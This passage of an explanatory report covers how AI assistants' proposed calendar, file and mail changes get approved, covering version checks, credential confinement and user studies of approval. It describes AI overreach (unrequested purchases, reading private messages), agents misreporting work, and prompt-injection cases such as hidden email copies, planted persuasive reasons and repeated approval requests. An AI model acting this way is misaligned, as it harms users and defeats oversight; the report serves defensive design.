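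These findings favour using software to enforce every limit it can express and relying on training for the rest. A read-only token or a tool that can only propose changes can enforce "Suggest, but don't change anything" exactly, so there is little reason to rely on an instruction in the context. For "Clear out the overdue tasks", however, no scope or bulk limit singles out the electricity bill, so the outcome depends on whether the model notices that the receipt is for the wrong quarter and whether it asks before deleting.

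## How a proposal becomes a change in the record

When an assistant's tool can only propose changes, the assistant puts its suggestions into a separate store, and a committing program that it does not control applies the accepted ones to the calendar. This protects the calendar only if the committing program writes exactly what the person accepted and the acceptance still makes sense at that point.

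Suppose that on Monday the assistant finds an email from the dentist's clinic offering to move Thursday's 10:00 appointment to Friday at 14:00. The clinic promises to hold the new slot until noon on Wednesday. The assistant proposes moving the calendar event to the new time.

### The fields of a proposal

If the assistant writes "I suggest moving the dentist to Friday" in the chat, the person can judge the idea, but no program can check it or carry it out. A structured proposal puts the same suggestion into fixed fields. Written out in full, the dentist proposal might look like this:

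| Field | The dentist proposal | What the field is for |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Event "Dentist", identifier d81f, main calendar | Rules out the daughter's dentist appointment |
| Operation | Update one event | Lets a program refuse other kinds of change |
| Old values | Thursday 10:00 to 10:45 | Shows the person what will disappear |
| New values | Friday 14:00 to 14:45 | Gives the exact values to write |
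| Versions read | Dentist: version 3; team review: version 8 | Reveals edits made since Monday |
| Reason | "Overlaps the team review" | Explains the suggestion |
| Source | The person's request; the clinic's email | Lets the person check the reason |
| Expiry | Wednesday 12:00 | Keeps a forgotten proposal from taking effect late |
| One-time key | k-5520 | Keeps the change from happening twice |

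Existing systems use different parts of this list. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace for assistants that edit office files. Each edit includes the name of whoever made it, the file, the type of operation, the new content and a hash of the file it started from. A hash is a short code computed from the content, so a changed file has a different one. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) defines a format for changes to an assistant's memory, in which a reviewer receives the operation, the assistant's identity, the original request, a comparison with the current state and an optional reason. *Mnemosyne* (2026), which deals with workflows written by AI, includes the one-time key in the proposal so that a program can check it before changing anything.

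The model should fill in only the fields it has to, which are the target, the new values, its reason and its source. The program can copy the old values and the versions from the reply it sent when the model read the calendar. If the program instead looked up the versions when the proposal arrived, it would miss any edit made between the reading and the proposal.

### From reading to a logged change

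The dentist proposal passes through seven steps:

1. The assistant lists Thursday's and Friday's events, and the program notes their versions.
2. The model calls a proposal tool with the target, the new values, the reason and the source.
3. Ordinary code checks the proposal without writing to the calendar.
4. The program stores the proposal apart from the calendar and gives the model only an identifier.
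5. The person sees the old and new values and approves, edits or refuses the change.
6. The committing program checks the versions, the expiry and the key, then updates the event.
7. It reads the event back, compares it with the approved values and logs the result.

k5n.us' *From a Sentence to a Calendar Event* describes a working assistant built along these lines by the developer of WebCalendar, a calendar application. The model only translates a sentence into a structured proposal, and ordinary code does everything else. Even the reading step produced errors at first. WebCalendar stores times in GMT, and an early version showed events four hours off because it read the stored times without converting them. It also listed events that the user had deleted, because WebCalendar only marks them as deleted. In a proposal, either error would put a wrong "before" in front of the person.

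In the checking step, the same assistant runs a copy of WebCalendar's rules for repeating events. If the model proposes an hourly meeting, which WebCalendar can't store, the code rejects the proposal and the assistant plans again. The code also works out the actual dates for the approval screen. For a request such as a standup on weekday mornings except Fridays, the screen lists when the meetings will take place, including any shift when the clocks change. A person can spot a wrong date in that list much more easily than a mistake in a repetition rule.

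Pimcore says the model should not handle the stored proposal after the fourth step, because language models can drop or invent fields when they copy long, structured data. Its server keeps the checked values and later applies them directly, and the review screen reads the same stored values. The screen shows the current and proposed values side by side. The person can approve or reject the proposal, or ask for a change such as a later time, in which case the assistant submits a new proposal. The scheduling assistant on k5n.us handles feedback similarly and saves its state while it waits, so a pending approval survives a restart.

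Reading the event back catches a write that the calendar accepted but stored differently, but it doesn't catch a change that was a bad idea. *A Building as a Repository* (Kuklev, 2026), which applies a similar process to architects' building models, separates three claims that programs often merge into one success message: the change was valid, it took effect, and the result is what people need. If nobody accepted the clinic's offer, the first two claims could be true of the dentist event while the third was false. If the reply to a write gets lost, Kuklev's system marks the outcome as unconfirmed and requires a check before any retry.

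The log should also cover refusals. *Mnemosyne* keeps rejected proposals along with the reasons. Without such a record, the assistant could find the same clash in its next session and suggest the same move to a person who has already rejected it.

### Keeping the write credential away from the assistant

Proposal access depends on keeping the assistant separate from the program that commits changes. With Google's scopes, the assistant could hold a token limited to calendar.events.readonly, and the committing program a second token with calendar.events. If the assistant can read the second token from a settings file, it can change the calendar without proposing anything.

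Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, call this requirement credential confinement. Only a small committing program, the adapter, holds the credential for the outside service, and it acts only if it finds a matching approval in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. They point out that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor usually run commands with access to the user's own credentials. Their design does not prevent this, because it relies on whoever deploys the assistant to keep the credential away from it. The same problem arises when a personal assistant works in a browser where the person is already logged in to the calendar.

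Evidence that the design works is limited. Approval records were rebuilt from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance, and a checking program caught every fault planted in synthetic workflows. This shows that a program can produce and check such records, but not how many mistakes the records prevent in use.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tie the credential to the approval even more closely. In their design for companies that share data, an assistant can draft a rule about who can see which data, but publishing the rule requires an approval document from a separate service. The assistant has no connection to that service or to the publishing function, so it cannot publish a rule by itself, whatever calls it makes.

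Pimcore grants permission to propose changes and permission to write directly through separate groups of tools, and the tools in a group can change. The group that now only proposes used to include the tool that creates objects directly, so an assistant with that group could create objects without approval. Anyone relying on such groups should check which tools each one contains, not just its name.

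A person can build a simple proposal system with files. In *Personal Agent OS*, Sasson keeps human-reviewed files about his preferences and work, and gives each of several assistants only the part it needs. An assistant that notices a lasting change sends a proposal to an inbox instead of editing the files. The computer can enforce this rule by denying the assistants write permission on those files. Otherwise, the rule depends on the assistants following an instruction.

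### The version check

Between Monday's proposal and the person's approval, the calendar can change:

| Time | What happens | Dentist event | Team review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:15 | The assistant reads both events and proposes the move | Version 3 | Version 8 |
| Tuesday 11:00 | The person moves the review to Wednesday | Version 3 | Version 9 |
| Tuesday 18:00 | The person, who has forgotten the clash is gone, approves the proposal | Version 3 | Version 9 |

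The committing program finds that the review is at version 9, but the proposal relied on version 8. The proposal is stale, so the program refuses to commit it and shows the person the reason. The dentist appointment stays on Thursday, where it no longer clashes with anything.

A time-of-check to time-of-use error occurs when a program checks something and acts on it after it has changed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study devoted to this error in language model agents. One of its defences combines the check and the action in a single tool, so that the model cannot pause between them. According to a later survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), three defences together lowered the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. A person can take a day to approve a proposal, so the system needs to check it again when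 committing the change, however careful the model was when it made the proposal.

Calendar services support part of this check. In Google Calendar, every event has an ETag, a version string that changes whenever the event does. Google's *Get specific versions of resources* explains that a program can send the ETag it last saw with an update or deletion, in an If-Match header. If the event has changed since, Google refuses the request with error 412, "Precondition failed". Outlook calendar events also have an ETag, as the example in Microsoft's *Update event* shows.

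If-Match alone would not have stopped the dentist move. The header applies to the event being changed, and the dentist event was still at version 3. The committing program also has to fetch the review and compare its version with the one in the proposal. Somebody could still move the review between this comparison and the write, but that gap is perhaps a second instead of a day and a half.

A proposal therefore needs a list of the records it depends on. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) has the assistant declare them, and a proposal made from an old state can still take effect if everything on the list is current, so a new meeting next month does not block the dentist move. If the list leaves out the review, the program will approve the move even when a change to the review has made it pointless. The program should therefore add every event mentioned in the proposal's reason to the list.

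A program that compares ETags can also refuse too often, because an ETag changes with any edit. If a colleague added an agenda to the review, the proposal would count as stale even though the clash remained. For records that a proposal depends on but doesn't change, the program can compare only the fields that matter, here the start and end times. It also has to search Friday afternoon again, because the proposal relies on that time being free and an empty slot has no ETag.

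After a refusal, the program should not simply try again. Google's sample code responds to error 412 by fetching the latest event, overwriting the new title with its own and resubmitting. According to a comment in the code, a real program may need better logic. Automatically retrying a proposal would apply Monday's approval to a situation the person had not seen when they gave it. The program should return the proposal to the assistant, which in this case would find no clash left to fix.

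Not every record has this protection. Google notes that conditional requests don't work for creating events in Google Calendar, so a program has to choose its own identifier for each event to prevent duplicates. Nylas, a company that sells tools for connecting to email, reports that Gmail's reference pages for changing messages and labels do not document If-Match. For mail, the committing program can only read the message again just before it acts. Pimcore checks the version without ETags, by comparing the date of the last modification with the one stored in the proposal. It also rechecks the person's permissions, because they may have lost access since Monday.

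### Tying the approval to the exact content

The log entry "approved, Tuesday 18:00" does not show what the person approved. If the assistant can alter the proposal after the person has read it, it can change a proposed time from Friday at 14:00 to Friday at 16:00 under the same approval.

Under European payment rules, the code that confirms an online payment must be linked to the amount and recipient the customer sees, and it becomes invalid if either changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same principle to assistants. In its design, a program on a separate machine converts each proposed call to a standard form and hashes it. The person's phone signs that hash, and the program then runs the stored call, whatever the assistant sends afterwards. If the assistant resubmits the call with different values, the hashes do not match and the changed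 call does not run.

The person may want to change the proposal before accepting it, for example by making the appointment an hour long. For this case, Bindschaedler and colleagues record separate hashes of the original, the edit and the result. The adapter carries out only the result, so the approved change includes the person's correction.

Approvals also need an expiry and a limit on use. If the assistant moves the dentist appointment from Thursday to Friday and the person moves it back on Wednesday, an old approval that still worked could move it to Friday again. One-time keys prevent a simple repeat, but *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) shows that they are not enough if a program can issue a fresh key for an approval it has already used, for instance after the assistant reports a timeout. Its method therefore counts uses against the approval itself, which covers one displayed action,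 one person and a fixed number of uses, which is one for the dentist appointment.

Many tools for building assistants lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of them in late 2026. Another program could change the action after approval in four of the eight tools where they could test this. In five, an approval worked twice if the program returned to an earlier saved state. A careful developer can close such gaps. The audit did not cover finished products such as Claude Code.

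The text on the approval screen must also come from a trustworthy source. In one test, an assistant asked to email a report to the user's boss added a hidden copy to a stranger. When the screen showed the assistant's own description, which left out the copy, all 15 language models acting as approvers accepted it. When the program built the screen from the stored call, both recipients appeared and all 15 models refused. Across the whole set of attacks, this change raised the share caught from 30% to 98%. Because the approvers were models, the test measures what information the screen reveals, not how well people would use it. Signing on a second device gave no measurable improvement over a trustworthy screen on the same computer.

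MCP's requests for input do not by themselves tie a person's answer, which can include a filled-in form, to a particular action. The server writes the question as free text, and in Kodathala and colleagues' test, a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical questions. A calendar server therefore has to remember which deletion it asked about and check the event's version again when the answer arrives.

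### What the assistant sees while a proposal waits

On Monday evening, while the dentist proposal is still pending, the person asks when they are free on Friday afternoon. If the assistant reads only the calendar, it may say 14:00 is free and propose something else for that time. If its tool lists the pending move as an ordinary event, the assistant may tell a colleague that the person will be at the dentist, even though they could still refuse the move. The tool can avoid both errors by listing pending changes along with the calendar's events and marking them as pending.

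Whether an assistant can see changes that are still awaiting approval depends on what the system stores. In *memorywire*, a pending memory stays invisible to the assistant until a reviewer approves it. That suits a store of facts, where a false entry, such as a trip to Turkey that never happened, could affect every later answer. An assistant that works on files needs to see its pending changes, because after renaming a file it has to find it under the new name to carry out the next step.

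Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system called YoloFS. The assistant works as if its changes had taken effect, but YoloFS keeps them in a staging area and leaves the original files untouched. After each command, the assistant sees a list of the files it created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier state. Only the user can commit or discard the changes, and the operating system rejects any commit from the assistant.

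To test whether seeing these effects helps, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks but mistook it for normal behaviour in the other three. In one of those three, a setup script replaced the user's settings with standard ones, and the assistant judged the new contents safe. The original files survived in all 11 tasks because nothing had been committed, but in those three, keeping them depended on the user noticing the change in the final review.

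Staging also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers from the user per task on average with YoloFS and 0.9 without, and it succeeded about equally often. The count covers only questions that hold up the assistant's work, not time spent on the final review. OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.4 without YoloFS.

Hua and colleagues measured the value of a final look more directly. They ran 57 file-editing tasks under two conditions, recording every change in both but showing the assistant the list of changes in only one.

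| Model | Score without the list | Score with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 48.1 | 51.9 |

All three models did better, but with only 57 tasks, the gains of 2.5 and 3.8 points could be partly chance. Hua and colleagues suggest that weaker editors gain most, which fits GPT-5.4 Mini, the model with the lowest score without the list. For a calendar, the equivalent would be to show the assistant its stored proposals before the person reviews them, in the same before-and-after form that the person will see.

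### Other forms of the same mechanism

In *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the model writes a short program that searches a collection of documents and saves a new one if the search finds nothing. The search runs immediately, but the system pauses before the save and lists the pending save with its full contents. If the person approves, the system reruns the program from the start, reuses the recorded search result and saves the document. If the person refuses, the program ends.

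This method needs no separate proposal tool, because a developer only has to mark the save function as requiring approval. But reusing the recorded search result brings back the problem of stale proposals. If a colleague saves a similar document while approval is pending, the program will still act on the earlier, empty search result and add a second document. A developer could prevent this by repeating the search inside the save function.

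A draft reply is a proposal that most people already know how to handle. In *I Called Them Suggestions*, Nordström describes a year of daily use of an assistant he built to sort his mail, draft replies and keep task lists. Each draft opens in his usual text editor, where he rewrites it and adds what the assistant missed before he approves it. He argues that people who hand control to AI become monitors whose attention drifts, and that a system of suggestions keeps them making the decisions. He describes only his own experience and doesn't report how many drafts he changed. A draft can become outdated if, for example, a clinic writes again before the person sends the reply. A program can check for this by comparing the newest message in the conversation with the one the assistant read.

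An invitation from the assistant's own calendar can also serve as a proposal. In the arrangement that ChatPRD describes, the person compares the invitation with the original email before accepting it. If something is wrong, the assistant deletes the event from its calendar and sends a corrected one, without touching anything else. However, the assistant remains the organizer, and an organizer can usually move an event after the guests have accepted, which changes the time in their calendars too.

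| System | Where the proposal waits | What the assistant sees meanwhile | What makes the change take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimcore | A database on the server | An identifier | The person approves, and the server applies the stored values |
| Cloudflare | The record of a paused program | Nothing, since the program has stopped | The person approves, and the saved call runs |
| YoloFS | A staging area | Files with its changes applied | The user commits the changes |
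| StagedWorkspace | A journal of edits | Files with its changes applied, and a list of the changes | The edits pass their checks and someone accepts them |
| memorywire | The memory store, marked as pending | Nothing when it searches its memory | A reviewer approves |
| Mail draft | The mailbox or a text file | The draft, if it can read that location | The person sends it |
| Invitation | The assistant's own calendar | The event, which it can still change | The person accepts |

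### Effects that cannot wait for approval

A program can stage a change, or hold it back, only if nothing outside depends on it yet. The text of an email can wait as a draft, but sending it cannot be staged. Reading cannot be staged either, because it cannot be undone once the assistant has seen a password, for example. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the assistant opens files it has no permission for, such as those holding login keys, but lets changes to project files go ahead in the staging area.

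For some proposals, the assistant has to act outside the record before it can propose anything. If the clinic had not offered a slot, the assistant would have had to write and ask for one, and the clinic might have held a place that the person didn't want. An ordinary change can also have outside effects that are easy to miss, such as the notices that may go to four guests when the team review moves. The approval screen should list these effects beside the new values, for example "four guests will receive an email".

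### Proposals that depend on each other

Moving the dentist appointment also requires a reply accepting the clinic's offer. If the person approves the move but overlooks the reply, the calendar will show the appointment on Friday, but the clinic will release the slot on Wednesday. The calendar and the mailbox are separate services, so no single commit can cover both. The safest order is to send the reply, wait for the clinic to confirm, and only then change the calendar. The proposal to change the calendar would list that confirmation as a dependency.

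Dependent proposals can also block each other without any outside change. If one proposal moves the dentist event and another adds the clinic's phone number to it, both based on version 3, committing the first raises the event to version 4 and makes the second stale. Pimcore avoids this by letting several calls add to one named proposal, which the person reviews once and accepts or rejects as a whole. A single decision works badly for the 12 overdue tasks, where the person may want to delete 11 and keep the electricity bill. For that case Pimcore can show a table with one row per item, so the person can approve some and reject others.

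Even a single approved group of changes can fail partway through. If one of a group of related changes to Pimcore's data definitions fails, Pimcore can't undo the earlier ones. It reports which changes took effect and which did not, and offers to have the assistant propose the rest. A program that moved the dentist event but failed to send the reply should likewise report which step failed, because a generic error message might lead the person to think nothing had happened.

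### Proposals written to persuade

Separating the programs keeps the assistant from committing its own proposals, but it can still influence the person who commits them. The reason field is free text, so a planted instruction in an email could make the model write "You already agreed to this with the clinic" in it. Kodathala and colleagues' approval screen puts the assistant's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted and builds everything else from the stored call. It also shows invisible characters, because an attacker can use thousands of blank characters to push the harmful part of a value off the screen. New values can also mislead, since an event's title may contain any text a stranger chose.

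A program can also win approval by asking repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues could test this in seven development tools, none of which limited how many requests an assistant could raise in one run. Their own system has such limits, but repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver. Merging duplicate proposals and blocking any that the person has just rejected would remove the easiest form of this pressure.

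The hardest proposals to judge are those that are accurate but have consequences elsewhere. Lee and Lee tested 90 small edits to a data-sharing agreement. Six changed only how the system classified a field, for example as more or less sensitive, and left the wording of the rules unchanged. All six changed who could see what, but a program that compared the old and new rules flagged none of them.

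The same can happen in a task list. Suppose a standing rule lets the assistant delete tasks labelled "routine" without asking. A proposal to add that label to "electricity bill" shows a before and after that look harmless, but accepting it means the assistant no longer has to ask before deleting the task. Lee and Lee would treat a change of classification as a change to the rules themselves. For the task list, the program would look up which standing rules use the label and show the consequence on the approval screen: "The assistant will be able to delete this task without asking."

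## How well people judge the proposals they are shown

A warning such as "The assistant will be able to delete this task without asking" protects the electricity bill task only if the person reads it and refuses the change. Someone who approves everything has in practice given the assistant write access. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how carefully people review what an assistant shows them.

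### Yan's simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US residents without software jobs supervise an assistant through the same scripted day. The assistant worked on an inbox and calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and the remaining travel plans in the evening. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were needed for the person's goals for the day, such as replying to a dinner host and booking a $35 airport ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

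Each participant used one of three designs. Some allowed or denied every action themselves. Others had an automated reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, which let an action run or passed it to the participant. The rest set standing rules at the start, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the journey time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Yan also built a classifier that sorts tools by consequence, but set the categories by hand for this study.

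| | Person approves each action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer, but that gap was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups. Standing rules removed seven prompts per person but did not reliably save time, partly because setting the rules took about half a minute. The saving could grow over a longer period, since people set the rules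 only once.

The automated reviewer passed all seven overreach actions to the person, so none ran without the person's approval. It also passed along three required actions and let the other eight run. The instructions had told participants in this group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so a prompt was a mild warning. They still approved 46% of the overreach actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by the group that saw a prompt for every action.

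### What people approved, and why

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when prompted. The number of prompts, in the last column, varies because people with a "never" or "automatic" rule saw no prompt.

| Overreach action | Person approves each action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 31 of 31 (100%) |
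| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the person is travelling | 21% | 30% | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 17 of 23 (74%) |

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, but a traveller may welcome a call to the airport or decide on the spot that they want insurance. Without the airport call, the overall approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%.

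Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, every participant answered questions about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should delete an old record it had not been asked to touch. In the group with standing rules, 56 prompts concerned a kind of overreach for which the participant had earlier answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered when they saw the particular case or clicked without much thought, but the study does not show which.

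Standing rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision until an action was proposed. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatic" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. This is understandable for spending, since a "never" rule would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. But 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, though they could not have known that when they set the rule. People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, and the other 15 ran under an "automatic" rule.

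People with standing rules also approved more of the overreach they saw. One reason may be that those who had chosen "never" got no prompts, which left a more permissive group to answer them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 133 approvals make up 54% of all 245 overreach actions in this group, including those that never produced a prompt, which is still higher than the rates in the other two groups. People who have set rules may assume that the rules have already screened anything that reaches them, but Yan did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control did not indicate good protection.

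The stakes were simulated, so no participant paid the $25 for the lounge pass, and the private messages were invented. People might take more care with their own money, or less when a prompt interrupts them. Yan is the study's only author but registered the outcome measures and exclusions in advance, which leaves less room for choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. Late in the recruitment, Yan assigned all new participants to standing rules, which raised that group from 16 people to 35. These late recruits did not cause the poor result for standing rules, which did even worse among the earlier, randomly assigned participants, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than individual approval and 19.0 points less than the automated reviewer.

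### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, and a busy assistant could produce that many every morning. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after receiving many. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. In the paper's own survey of software practitioners, only 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully.

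A high approval rate can come from careful review as well as from fatigue. If 97 of every 100 proposals are sound, someone who reads them all closely will approve 97, only three fewer than someone who approves everything without reading. The two reviewers differ only on the three bad proposals, and an overall approval rate doesn't show how those were judged.

Zhong and colleagues found more direct evidence in 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. User review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on a mode that allows every action, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script permits everything in the script. The reports come from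 users who had problems, so they don't show how common such habits are.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a program that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because a dangerous request arrives after hundreds of routine ones. The paper supports this with modelling, not a study of people. Yan's results show no such effect, since the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, but a few minutes of testing is too short to detect fatigue that builds up over weeks.

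People can also stop checking because the assistant has been reliable. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One said they examined a system's work at first but became "mindless" once it was doing a good job. The experiments may therefore overstate how well people catch bad proposals, because bad proposals were common in them. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, whereas the best model in the WorkBench rerun caused a harmful side effect in about 2% of tasks. A person checking that model's work would see about 50 sound results for every bad one.

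An assistant that asks less often needs a way to decide when to ask. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing such methods and uses it to test six designs for involving users in permission decisions, across three scenarios and three kinds of simulated user. User input was critical and could significantly improve privacy and security. AI help could make deciding easier for users, and no design was best in every scenario. In one example, an email asks the assistant to forward the details of a family reunion. The user may be the only one who knows whether the sender is a relative, so an automated reviewer can't settle the question, however capable it is.

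Simulated users can be set to tire, but they make only the mistakes their designers gave them. *Janus* is therefore better evidence for comparing designs under stated assumptions than for predicting how many bad proposals a person would catch. According to Yan, one of the designs turns a single decision into a broader rule, and the simulations showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues predict a person's decisions from factors they identified in a user study. One weakness of a system that learns from past approvals is that it would also learn from the careless ones.

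*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. In that comparison, the strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. This fits Yan's results, where the 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without anyone having to notice them, while people who were shown a prompt often let the same actions through.

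### What the screen should show

A careful reader can still approve a bad proposal if the screen leaves out what makes it bad. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, but sending the file would break the user's instruction to share only totals.

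Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 proposals from email and calendar work, shared documents and purchasing. Half of the proposals broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
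| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. For a calendar, these would include the event's title and date, the request as the person typed it, and whatever the assistant read or did that bears on the change. Kodathala and colleagues' earlier test of approval screens used language models as reviewers. Hossain and colleagues' result suggests that people also benefit from seeing exactly what will run.

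Stating the consequence may help further. On the last screen, people read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the proposed send would transfer it to the auditor. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful proposals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals with either screen.

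The fuller screens took more time and effort. Compared with the short description, the screen that stated the consequence doubled the median decision time and raised the average score on a standard workload questionnaire from 27 to 43. At 33 seconds each, 20 proposals a day would take 11 minutes. That is too long for ticking off errands but probably worthwhile for an email with an attachment. People also refused slightly more of the legitimate proposals. In a calendar this usually does little harm, because the assistant can propose the change again. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful proposals.

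Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested a label such as "You did not ask for this". Hossain and colleagues deliberately showed no verdict and let people compare the action with the instruction themselves. In Yan's simulated day, such a label might have made people reconsider the lounge pass. But a program would have to decide what the person had asked for. "Clear out the overdue tasks" could mean deleting them, and if the program wrongly assumed it did, the missing label would suggest that the person had asked for the deletion. Quoting the request next to the proposed change avoids this problem because the person does the comparing.

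A consequence statement also depends on the program that produces it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitoring program to supply the evidence. In 120 test cases that contained a violation, it raised an alert in 107, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six. They recommend showing reviewers where evidence is missing, since a reviewer who sees only a confident summary has no reason to look further.

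### SemanticCommit

In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when a program marks the places that need attention. Their tool, SemanticCommit, helps people add new information to a list of notes, such as an assistant's memory of their preferences. Suppose the list says "book the dentist in the morning" and the person adds "keep mornings free for writing". The tool highlights the older note as a possible conflict, explains why, and offers to revise or delete it. The person has to confirm each change. They can also ask the tool to find conflicts without proposing edits.

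Twelve people used both SemanticCommit and ChatGPT Canvas, an editor in which a person can ask ChatGPT to change a document. They had to work three new pieces of information into each of two 30-item lists, one describing a computer game and the other containing an assistant's memories about a student's finances.

| Average per task | SemanticCommit | ChatGPT Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Edits of all kinds | 5.83 | 3.5 |
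| Edits that the participant triggered one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |

Six of the 12 participants always looked for conflicts before making changes, mostly one note at a time. Participants said that SemanticCommit gave them more control, and their ratings after each task showed no significant difference in workload, though a study this small could easily have missed a moderate one. Participants did more of the work themselves with SemanticCommit, but Vaithilingam and colleagues did not score the accuracy of the finished lists, so it is unclear whether this produced better records.

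With both tools, some participants assumed there was no conflict where the tool had not flagged one. Canvas failed to find any conflicts in 18 cases, and in nine of them the participant accepted the result without checking further. Five participants using SemanticCommit skipped parts of the list that it had not highlighted. Yet most participants had said they would not trust AI to make changes unless they checked them.

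For this reason, Vaithilingam and colleagues tuned the tool to flag too much rather than too little. In a technical test, it found 1.6 times as many of the real conflicts as a model that received the whole list at once, but a smaller share of its flags were correct. Four participants dismissed the false alarms before working on the rest. A program that reviews the 12 overdue tasks could likewise flag every task that mentions a payment or a deadline. The person would have to dismiss a few harmless flags, but the program would flag "electricity bill".

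### Explanations and confidence

Review screens often include the assistant's reasons or a record of its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that this information can make people more confident without making them more accurate. They ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, a participant believed a log entry that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

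The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps, more with citations to its sources, and most with a list of the task's requirements. The last study tested a new screen that showed these requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Among people who missed an error, those using the new screen were more confident that the agent was right than those using the older one. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

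An approval screen for the dentist appointment could apply this by first stating that the clinic has agreed to Friday at 14:00 and that the person is free then, since the move depends on both. It should link to the clinic's email. An account of how the assistant searched the calendar and weighed the free slots is more likely to reassure the person than to help them find a mistake.

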